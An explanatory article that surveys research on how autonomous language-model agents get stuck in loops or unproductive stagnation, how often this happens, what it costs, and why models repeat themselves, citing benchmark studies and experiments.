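# How autonomous agents detect that they are stuck and recover

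## What does it mean for an agent to be stuck?

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. An action may be a web search, a terminal command, a click or the movement of a robot arm. People call an agent stuck when it repeats an action that has already failed, circles between two states, or keeps busy without getting closer to its goal. The problem predates language models and has a long literature in reinforcement learning, but most of the evidence on language-model agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

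### The cycle of action and observation

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical harness. On each turn, the harness builds the model's input from the task and the history so far. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call. The harness executes the call and appends the result, called the observation, to the history, and the next turn begins. The sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task is called a run, or trajectory.

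Two features of this design can leave an agent stuck. A permission layer sorts every action into allowed, forbidden or in need of approval, so the agent may be unable to take actions that would solve the task. And when a tool fails, the harness passes the error message back to the model as an ordinary observation. The model can then react, but a failing call never halts the program. As Fan and colleagues note, an agent can repeat the same failing call until it reaches its step limit.

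The history grows with every turn, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the simplest version of Fan and colleagues' harness, a run that outgrew the window ended with an error. Most harnesses therefore use context compression, in which they cut old tool outputs to stubs or have a model summarise the older part of the history. The agent then chooses its actions partly based on a summary of what it did.

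In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions using a policy, a function that takes what the agent currently observes and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. A language model can serve as the policy, so the two families of agent overlap. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run. A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step. Rewards are sparse in *ALFWorld* (2020), a text-based simulator of household chores that many of the studies use. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the reward there as typically 1 for completing the task and 0 at every other step, so an agent that does everything except the last action gets the same total as one that does nothing.

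### A definition of a loop

Everyday definitions of "stuck" take a lot of judgment to apply. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) used a language model to label the stuck steps in recorded runs, instructing it to look for error loops or for several steps without "meaningful progress". The model had to decide how many steps counted as several and which progress was meaningful.

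For loops there is something stricter. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give each step t a signature made of the tool call aₜ and the observation oₜ that came back:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

Here κ normalises the call, so differences in spacing or argument order do not count, but the observations must match byte for byte. Step t is a repeat if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i, which need not be the one just before. A run loops if it contains at least one repeat.

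In their example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server, and another marks a server as visited. The agent searches from row 3, column 0, and gets back the coordinates 3,0. It then runs the same search twice more and gets the same result, because it hasn't marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are repeats because they return information the agent already has.

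A test for whether an agent is stuck should include the observation each call returns, because repeating a call is sometimes correct. Suppose an agent starts a long computation and checks its status twice, getting "running" the first time and "finished" the second. The two calls are identical, but the agent was right to make the second one. A test on the calls alone would flag it. Such cases are common. When Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on coding problems recast as tool-use tasks, 29.9% of its repeated calls returned something new.

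The definition still flags some agents that aren't stuck and misses some that are. If the computation is still running at the second check, the answer is the same as before, so a sensible wait counts as a repeat. If every answer includes the time of day, no two match, and an agent can poll a dead process forever without a repeat being counted. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea before the agent acts, by checking whether it has already taken the next action in the same observed state. The paper leaves the step counter and the growing history out of the state because those change even when nothing else does.

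One repeated call is also weak evidence that an agent is stuck, since a run can contain a repeat and still succeed. An agent can also be stuck without repeating itself, so loops, stagnation and being stuck need separate definitions. A loop is a repeated action that returns an observation the agent already has. Stagnation is a stretch in which the actions may vary but no progress signal improves, where a progress signal is any measure of nearness to the goal, such as the number of tests a program passes. An agent is stuck when it is in a loop or in stagnation *and* is unlikely to get out by continuing in the same way. This second condition is a prediction, so the record of a run can support it, sometimes very strongly, but cannot confirm it.

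### The forms it takes

The simplest form of being stuck is exact repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that typed the line "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times.

An agent can also oscillate between two states. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes a phone-operating agent, OS-Atlas, that may keep clicking the Bluetooth switch when its task is to turn Bluetooth on, so that Bluetooth goes on and off repeatedly. Chen and colleagues' definition covers this from the third click, because that click and its result match the first. A rule that compared each step only with the one before it would miss the repetition, because consecutive clicks have opposite results.

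The formal test misses near-repetition, because no two calls are equal if the wording changes a little each time. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, a shopping agent typed garbled search queries that ran two product names together and returned no results. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) addresses this by comparing blocks of steps. A judge, which can be a language model, decides whether a block of k steps repeats the meaning of the previous k steps with no observable progress. But near-repetition doesn't always mean that an agent is stuck. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls in about three quarters of Qwen3-8B's tasks, and when the full history was available, these calls were more frequent in the tasks it solved than in those it failed. They limited their own definition to exact repeats because trying small variations is often a normal part of searching.

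Sometimes a stuck agent repeats its reasoning. In the tests behind *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model, anonymised as Model E, tended to settle on an idea and reuse the same plan after it had failed. Repeated actions often followed from the unchanged plan.

Varied activity without progress is harder to detect because the agent's record looks healthy. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) call this the "progress mirage". They followed one deployed agent for six weeks and 61 work cycles. Every cycle produced new analysis, and every cycle that was up for evaluation passed the agent's own check, but outcomes in the world stagnated. Park and Choi offer this single deployment as motivation for their experiments, not as proof, but it clearly illustrates stagnation without a loop.

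Finally, there may be an obstacle that no permitted action removes. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created such cases by having several models solve a task, noting which tools appeared in all the successful runs, and removing those tools. For instance, an agent that has to make a payment has no payment tool. Human checkers agreed that over 94% of a sample of these tasks had become impossible. The nine models tested were explicitly told to judge first whether the task was feasible, but they still carried on in between 23.5% and 73.9% of cases. Such an agent may go on to show any of the other forms of being stuck, and it can't recover until somebody outside supplies the tool or changes the task.

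### Slow, finished, or facing the impossible

Three other conditions are easy to confuse with being stuck.

An agent that seems stuck may just be slow. After its searches failed, the shopping agent with the garbled queries went back to the home page, browsed by category, found the second product and completed the task in 13 actions instead of the 9 it needed. An observer who saw only the failed searches could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that it was stuck.

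An agent may also have finished its task without recognising it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to turn on a lamp, turns it on, and then keeps wandering through the house. Most benchmarks record this as the same failure as never finding the lamp. To separate the two, the paper scores 20 models on simulated household tasks, on whether the world ended up in the right state and, separately, on whether the agent also ended the run with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the right state in almost the same share of tasks, 40.4% and 39.9%, but their scores were 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. InternVL reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported in 201 of them, and most of what it did after reaching the goal was walk around.

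An agent can also get stuck because its task is impossible. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent told to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, although YouTube only launched in 2005. The agent sorted the videos by upload date and scrolled endlessly. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes feasibility, which depends only on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. "Impossible" therefore describes a task, while "stuck" describes a run, and an agent can face an impossible task without getting stuck. For example, if a task requires a payment, the agent may notice at the outset that it has no payment tool and report this.

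These conditions can be nearly impossible to tell apart during a run, because the agent has only its own actions and observations to go on. The scrolling agent sees new videos on every screen, as it would if its video really were a hundred screens down. The agent with the lamp receives no message that the job is done. In the mechanical puzzle of *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a failed attempt to move a joint changes nothing, so the next observation is the same as the last and doesn't suggest a different move. Context compression can make matters worse. As the formal appendix of *DeLoop* points out, a history in which the agent has already tried an action and one in which it has not can shrink to the same summary. No method that relies on that summary alone can then tell a new action from a repeated one.

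These distinctions matter because each case needs a different response. A stuck agent needs to change something, whereas a slow one needs time, and interrupting it may throw away good work. A finished agent needs to stop, and urging it on can spoil the result. The Bluetooth may end up off, for example, or, as in *Are We There Yet?* (2026), an agent that has added the one worksheet the user wanted may go on adding more. An agent facing an impossible task should also stop, but it should explain what stands in the way. In Cheng and colleagues' payment task, recognising the problem early costs less than a tenth as much as carrying on to failure.

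*Agentic Self-Awareness* also considers when a blocker becomes visible. A missing prerequisite or a contradiction in the instructions may be visible from the start, and the agent should raise a contradiction with the user. Other tasks are traps, where the input looks usable and the blocker appears only during the work, so the agent is right to begin and then stop when it finds the blocker.

### A tomato in a microwave

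A run from Yu and colleagues shows how ordinary each step can look when an agent is stuck. In ALFWorld, the agent has to put a cool tomato in the microwave. On each turn in the simulated kitchen, it picks from a list of permitted actions, such as going to the fridge or opening a cabinet. According to *StateAct* (2024), this type of task has three parts: finding the tomato, cooling it with the fridge, and putting it in its place. The agent runs on Jev, a "decision model" that scores the available actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. Jev has found the tomato and put it in the microwave without cooling it first.

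The agent now examines the microwave and finds it closed. It opens the door, sees the tomato, and closes the door at step 25. At step 26 it examines the microwave again and again finds it closed. The call and the observation both match an earlier step, so by the formal definition step 26 is a repeat and the run loops. For step 27 Jev proposes to examine the microwave a third time.

Each of these actions makes some sense on its own. Looking at a closed microwave is reasonable if the agent doesn't know what is in it, and closing the door on the tomato fits the goal, which requires a tomato in the microwave. Only the tomato's temperature is wrong, and opening and closing the door won't change that. The agent can still finish the task by taking the tomato out and cooling it, and the kitchen has what it needs to do so. Compression hasn't hidden the past from Jev either, because it receives its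 full history and a table of confirmed facts with every decision.

Unusually, we can tell whether Jev is stuck or merely slow, because Yu and colleagues also let it attempt the task without help. It was still trying when the run ended at the 100-step limit.

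## How often do agents get stuck, and what does it cost?

Published rates of getting stuck range from a few percent of runs to more than 95%. Part of this spread is real, but much of it comes from differences in what researchers count as being stuck and which runs they look at.

### Rates and definitions

The "HEAD NORTH" example comes from the *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), run by government AI safety institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the cybersecurity part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string. They used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 much harder ones from Cybench, with ten attempts at each. The institutes did not name the models, so it is hard to say how far the results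 apply to current ones.

The institutes counted a run as repetitive if the agent made the same tool call, with the same arguments, on three or more turns in a row. This happened in 12.4% of Model F's runs and 28.9% of Model E's. They counted a run as having stagnant reasoning if two consecutive passages of reasoning had a Jaccard similarity above 75%, meaning that more than 75% of their combined words appeared in both. This happened in 3.6% of Model F's runs and 55.3% of Model E's, a much wider gap.

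The models also failed in different ways. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, and Model E in fewer than 10%. The institutes write that repetition "often appears to be the trigger" for giving up in Model F, where the agent repeats itself for a while after a line of reasoning fails, and then quits. Model E tended to carry on until it used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which happened in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. Doubling the budget hardly raised its success rate. On turns 71 and 72 of one run, an agent announced in identical words that it was giving up because the system did not respond.

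Model E repeated itself more than twice as often as Model F but still tended to solve more tasks. A lower repetition rate doesn't show that an agent is better, since an agent that quits early has less time to repeat itself.

The institutes' rule also doesn't compare what the calls return, so three moves north count as repetition even if they reach three new places. Chen and colleagues, whose definition does compare results, found loops in 29.0% of Qwen3-8B's runs on CodeGym, their main set of tool-use tasks. That is almost exactly Model E's rate, but the match means little because the two figures measure different things. In the same study, Qwen3-8B looped in 96.5% of runs on ScienceWorld, another environment with its own rule for repeats.

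The rates look lower in everyday coding. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review 42,807 runs of coding agents at Meta, and the model flagged 5.21% of them for "infinite loops", meaning cycles of repetitive action or reasoning with little or no progress. Many of these runs were presumably routine jobs, whereas researchers tend to pick benchmark tasks because they are hard for agents.

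*BrowserForge* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with "unproductive repetition" in 71% of the browser runs in its error analysis. This is the sum of three patterns. The agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same in 29% of runs, went back at least three times in 22%, and ended with five or more scrolls in a row in 20%. The first pattern is clearly a loop, but going back three times or scrolling to the bottom of a long page may be ordinary browsing. The total is also correct only if no run showed more than one pattern.

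The same rule can detect loops reliably in one model but not in another. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, tested a rule that flags three near-identical actions in a row. The rule was reliable for the open-weight model Qwen3.5, whose loops were obvious. Qwen3.5 made 38 identical swipes in one run, and the rule flagged 60 of its 119 failures in one test setting. But with the strongest models, the rule flagged so much harmless scrolling that the researchers did not use it to count their loops. Ranking models by this rule would have made the strongest ones look worse than they were.

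### What looping runs cost

Chen and colleagues found that, on average across six models, 59.5% of runs with at least one loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. All six models ran with context compression, which makes loops more common.

| Model | Looping runs that failed (%) | Loop-free runs that failed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 67.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 47.7 | 23.1 |
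| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4 | 12.8 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 11.7 | 35.9 |

The gap between looping and loop-free runs widens as the models get better at the tasks. Qwen3-8B fails so often anyway that a loop is a fairly weak predictor of how a run will end. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a looping run was four times as likely to fail as a loop-free one.

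Looping runs are also longer. For Qwen3-8B, they took 10.5 more actions on average than loop-free runs, and their transcripts were about 11,000 tokens longer. Only 6.5 of their actions were repeats, so they would have been about four actions longer even without the repetition. Looping runs may therefore differ from loop-free runs in other ways too.

An agent in ordinary use can run up costs without anything visibly going wrong. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a trial at Funnel, a company whose data agent answers questions by querying company databases. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or to Claude Opus 4.8. GLM executed the same query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another.

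Every one of those queries succeeded, so a check for errors would have found nothing. In one of the two runs, the agent tried to get more data than it had received, but the tool only ever showed a preview of 20 rows. GLM never recognised the limit, so it queried again and got the same 20 rows.

GLM took 14% longer than Opus to finish, even though it needed only 7.8 seconds per model call against 18.1 for Opus. It made an average of 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus. armincat largely blames the harness, which had no safeguard against repeated calls and whose saved instructions mentioned tables that did not exist. Opus got around most of these problems. The recommended fixes include labelling previews as previews and telling the agent how to fetch the rest.

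### Do loops cause the failures?

A hard task can make an agent both loop and fail, without the loop causing the failure. The institutes found much more repetition on tasks that their models usually failed. Anything that prolongs a run also gives the agent more chances to loop. In Chen and colleagues' runs with compression, 4.1% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were repeats, compared with 42.8% of steps 16 to 20.

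*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs of coding agents were 14.0% to 111.9% longer than successful ones for every agent it examined. But hard tasks produce long runs whatever the outcome. When the study compared runs on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the failed runs were shorter. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites this reversal as a result from 9,374 runs. The gap between looping and loop-free runs also comes from comparing runs on different tasks, so it too may reflect task difficulty.

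Chen and colleagues' data also give a more direct reason to doubt that loops themselves cause the failures. They calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure in tasks where a behaviour occurs by the odds in tasks where it does not. With the full history available, the ratio was 1.62 for loops and 2.00 for repeated calls that returned something new. Checking on something that has changed is useful work, so it's hard to see why it would make an agent fail more than a pointless repeat does. More likely, tasks that need a lot of checking are harder.

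A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success rises. Chen and colleagues first tried a blocker, which stops a repeated call from executing and returns the earlier result with a warning. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with an executed loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. Loops could still be causing failures, because the agent proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks and so kept using turns on them.

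They then trained the models to stop choosing repeats. In Qwen3-14B, training cut the share of looping runs by 30.6 percentage points, and looping runs had failed 23.1 points more often than loop-free ones. If loops caused that whole gap, success should have risen by about 7 points (0.306 × 23.1), and it rose by 7.2. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B predicts a rise of almost 9 points, but the actual rise was 0.8.

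The match for the 14B model may be partly coincidence, since training can change more than how often a model loops. Still, the contrast suggests that a loop prevents success mainly when the agent could otherwise have solved the task. Qwen3-8B often had no better approach once it stopped repeating itself. Its success rate stayed about the same, but its average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5.

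*Probing an Embodied LLM* offers some evidence of a different kind that loops cause failure. In its mechanical puzzle, conditions with more loops had less success (a correlation of −0.69). The researchers also added random errors to what the agent was told about the joints, which should have made the puzzle harder. A moderate amount of this noise came with fewer loops and more success, whereas added difficulty alone should have increased both loops and failures. The noise could have helped in some other way, but a plausible explanation is that it broke up repetition.

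Loops waste steps and are a useful warning of failure. They probably also cause some failures, but the raw 26-point gap is a poor estimate of how many.

### Do stronger models get stuck less?

Stronger models usually get stuck less often on the same tasks. People won't necessarily see fewer stuck agents, though, because they give stronger models harder and longer work.

Success in simple text worlds is weak evidence of whether agents can tell when they are stuck, because they can evidently score well there without noticing much. Trained agents now complete about 90% of the household tasks in ALFWorld. But in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits places in a fixed order and checks only whether the object it needs is there. It solved all 134 games in rooms that were new to it, in an average of 9.7 steps.

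Chen and Chen then tested whether the agents notice failure. In one test, they replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." The best trained agent, a 7B model that solves 91.8% of the games, almost never changed its next action in response. In another test, they made 30% of its attempts to handle an object fail silently. It repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases and usually moved on as if the action had worked. It still solved 87.3% of the games because it detected the failure later, when its next planned action was unavailable. Such an agent rarely loops in ALFWorld, but that may not hold in environments where following a routine isn't enough to finish the task.

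Meta's production data seem to point the other way. Nanda and colleagues found infinite loops in 2.18% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% with Claude Opus 4.5, the larger of two models from late 2025. The difference is too big to be chance, and Opus was better at following instructions, so it was not worse in every respect. However, developers may well have used Opus for harder jobs, in which case the figures reflect differences in the work as much as in the models.

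In studies that give every model the same tasks, stronger models usually loop less. *TIDE* (2026) found that most of the models it tested looped often, but within a family the larger models looped less, and the very large DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly looped in five environments. Chen and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. With the full history, Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters looped in 29.0%, 33.3% and 26.0% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped less than the two smaller Gemini models it was tested with, but still looped in 21.3% of runs. A model family can therefore hardly loop in one study and loop in a fifth of its runs in another, depending on the tasks and the definition of looping.

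The newest measurements on long tasks come from *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested seven models on 1,514 questions that required searching files, databases and the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, two of the weaker models, repeated an identical action in 28% to 29% of their runs. They also gave up in about 15%, mostly on questions that at least one of the strongest models could answer. The strongest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, spent almost all their runs on productive work. When they failed, they had usually picked the wrong data or missed a source.

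The harness can greatly affect how long an agent runs. On one of the five benchmarks, none of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 model calls in the basic setup, but 42% did when the harness compressed the agent's memory after every step. On one question, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it.

A strong model's advantage can also disappear on harder tasks. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether agents can get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. On the easy level, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of tasks and had a recovery rate of 62%. On the medium level, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of tasks, with recovery rates of 29% and 17%. On the hardest level, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best recovery rate, at 12%, and most models hardly ever recovered.

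## Why do language-model agents repeat themselves?

Some repetition comes from the way language models generate text, and it appears even when a model has no tools. Other causes arise only in agents: the model reads a growing record of its own earlier turns, the harness may delete part of that record, and training may have reinforced repetition. Several of these causes can act in the same run, so the most useful experiments change one at a time and check whether the repetition changes.

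### Text generation

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the model draws from the probabilities it learned in training. Lowering T makes the most probable token even more likely. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1 have probabilities of about 88% and 12% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same input then gives the same output.

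In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) used competition mathematics to test nine open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The study drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word fragments at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%.

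Developers often train a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the hardest third and 13% of responses to the easiest third. The two Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on easy problems, often because they found the answer and then kept repeating that they would present it.

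What the paper calls risk aversion is one way a learning error can become a loop. Suppose at some point in a proof, the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The correct step differs from problem to problem, and the model cannot distinguish it from the other plausible steps. The best it can do in training is to spread the 70% evenly over all n plausible steps, giving each a probability of 0.7/n. Restating a fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. With five plausible steps, each gets 14%, so greedy decoding picks the restatement. The model is then at nearly the same point in the proof, so it restates the fact again.

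To test this, the researchers trained a small network from scratch to walk through graphs. In each graph, a path led from a start node to a hub with five branches, one of which ended at the goal. At each step, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise jumped back to the start. Choosing the branch was the only hard decision. With greedy decoding, the network often shuttled between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches, which made the right branch easier to learn, the loops essentially disappeared.

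Loops also appeared when no decision was hard. In a second version, the training walks picked a branch at random, followed it to the end, and started again if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner would give each branch a 20% probability. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the hub. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice. The network visited its favoured branch almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at higher temperatures.

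Some of this persistence must have come from what the network had learned rather than from copying its own earlier choices. Its second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60% of pairs of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never picks that branch, so there was no earlier choice of it to copy.

A higher temperature removes most loops but doesn't correct the learning errors, which can still make outputs longer. In a version of the hard graph task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the network at T = 1 took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the task with only slight errors, the network and a perfect learner took nearly the same number of steps. At high temperature, OpenThinker3 largely stopped looping, but its responses were still much longer than its teacher's.

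The graph tasks are much simpler than real reasoning, but one of the paper's examples suggests that risk aversion occurs there too. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, was asked for a probability about letters paired into two-letter words, and it got stuck repeating that each word is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response off just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. Using GPT-5 as a judge, they found a key insight into the problem in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

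All of these loops occur within a single output. An agent that repeats a tool call gets a result between calls, which should give it a reason to do something else, but it still generates each call by the same procedure. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, which may account for part of its 29.0% loop rate.

### Imitation of the agent's own history

Language models are good at continuing a pattern, which is why a few examples in a prompt can teach them a new task. During a long run, many of the examples in an agent's context are its own earlier turns, including the bad ones, so it can end up repeating them.

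Repetition can therefore make further repetition more likely. In the hard graph task, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only looped between the start and the hub. This barely changed how the network began its walks, but once it started to loop, its probability of jumping back to the start climbed towards 1. Ordinary training text also contains some passages that repeat many times, so language models could learn the same tendency from it.

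Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for imitation in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. When writing the tenth token of a new reply, for instance, the model gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies rose, while attention to the environment's messages stayed about the same.

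We would expect this pattern from copying, but it doesn't show that copying causes the repetition. Wan and colleagues also measured task scores with a shortened history. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight environments with its full history and 68.9 when the harness cut the history back to the latest round whenever it reached 12 rounds. Its score in a maze rose from 39 to 83. However, the gain could come from less copying, fewer visible errors or less text.

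In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a model's earlier errors from the effect of the task's length. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then checked whether it updated the total correctly at turn 100. They counted from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

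Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after a correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the harness may have helped by removing their earlier reasoning from the history. Many current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may affect them less.

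The experiment measured mistakes rather than repeated actions, and most agents do work very different from adding numbers. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in the shopping benchmark WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is partly subjective.

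Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a controlled test in ALFWorld. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time if no action had failed, and 6.7% if failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. As with loops, task difficulty could explain this gap. The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and inserted either failed turns or, for comparison, neutral turns of the same length into the history. The simulated house and the number of actions left stayed the same.

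Three failed turns lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, and three neutral turns lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9, so most of the harm came from the extra text. Across all settings, the failures themselves lowered the rate by an additional 1.9 to 3.8 points. This effect is real but small compared with the 33-point gap between ordinary runs, much of which is probably due to task difficulty.

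Neither experiment measured whether the agent tries the same thing again. Gumaan (2026) measured this in *Feedback That Backfires* for six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan broke correct tool calls in typical ways, such as leaving out a required argument or making the tool's name plural, then compared the probability that a model would write the broken call before and after the history showed that call failing.

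The failure record made the models more likely to write the broken call. Among four candidate calls, the broken call's probability rose from 6% to 54%. With greedy decoding, the models never wrote the exact broken call before the record was added, but wrote it in 19% of cases afterwards.

Gumaan then split the effect in two. Let C be the history before the attempt, a the failed call, e its error message and n a neutral reply that acknowledges the call without saying whether it worked. The change in log-probability is the sum of two parts:

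log p(a | C, a, e) − log p(a | C) = [log p(a | C, a, n) − log p(a | C)] + [log p(a | C, a, e) − log p(a | C, a, n)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the call's wording in the history, and the second is the effect of learning that the call failed. The wording accounted for 83% of the damage. When the harness described the failure without quoting the call, the effect fell by 76%. The error message made the models less likely to repeat the failed action in one of the two test environments, but the wording had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

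These results may not carry over fully to ordinary agents, which usually run on much larger models. Gumaan also chose the failing calls, so the models were unlikely to write them at first, and that probability had plenty of room to rise. When an agent fails with its own most likely action, the probability of that action is already high and has less room to rise.

### Falling entropy and noisy perception

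If repetition makes further repetition more likely, an agent's actions should become more predictable before it enters a loop. Duan, Shieh and colleagues found this in command-line agents in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*. They used token probabilities to calculate the entropy of the agents' actions, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the options. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted away from its level in loop-free runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

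Falling entropy could help cause a loop, or it could be a symptom of the agent having nothing new to try. Duan and colleagues partly tested this by raising the temperature adaptively, which makes the agent's choices more varied. The loop rate fell from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Predictable choices therefore seem to contribute, but most loops remained. In the mathematics experiments, a higher temperature removed nearly all loops. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent deep in a run has a long history that makes it more likely to repeat the same action.

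Variety can also come from what the agent perceives. The mechanical puzzle in *Probing an Embodied LLM* has four joints that block one another in hidden ways, and the agent has 20 moves to free one of them. OpenAI's o1 first chose moves for a robot arm to carry out. The model solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the joints. It reached that success rate within 11 moves with ordinary images and within 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of a move far more often from images.

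The researchers suspected that the misreadings were helping, so they tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o, where they reported the wrong outcome of a move with a set probability. With no errors, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials, and about 80% of trials contained a loop, defined as a sequence of at least three moves that occurred twice. When 40% of outcomes were wrong, the loop rate was about 26% lower and the success rate was 2.85 times as high. Error rates above 40% made both worse.

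A false report may help because it changes what the agent sees after a failed move. Since the researchers added the noise themselves, the evidence that it reduced the loops is fairly good, but the link between fewer loops and more success is only a correlation. Both models are old, and each noise level had only 30 trials.

### Lost records

Even if old turns encourage repetition, deleting them can make it worse, because an agent that has no record of an action has no reason to avoid trying it again. In Gumaan's tests, deleting a failed attempt before the next try made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The deletion restored the history that had led to the failure, so the model tended to make the same choice.

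Context compression can also make agents repeat themselves. In Chen and colleagues' CodeGym tests, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3% when the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7% at 2,048 tokens.

Because compression only happens in longer runs, Chen and colleagues also compared three Gemini models with and without compression on just the tasks in which it had occurred. The effect evidently depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate still rose from 33.1% without compression to 61.9% with it, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's only rose from 40.8% to 47.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates over all tasks were 44.0% with the full history and 43.7% with summaries.

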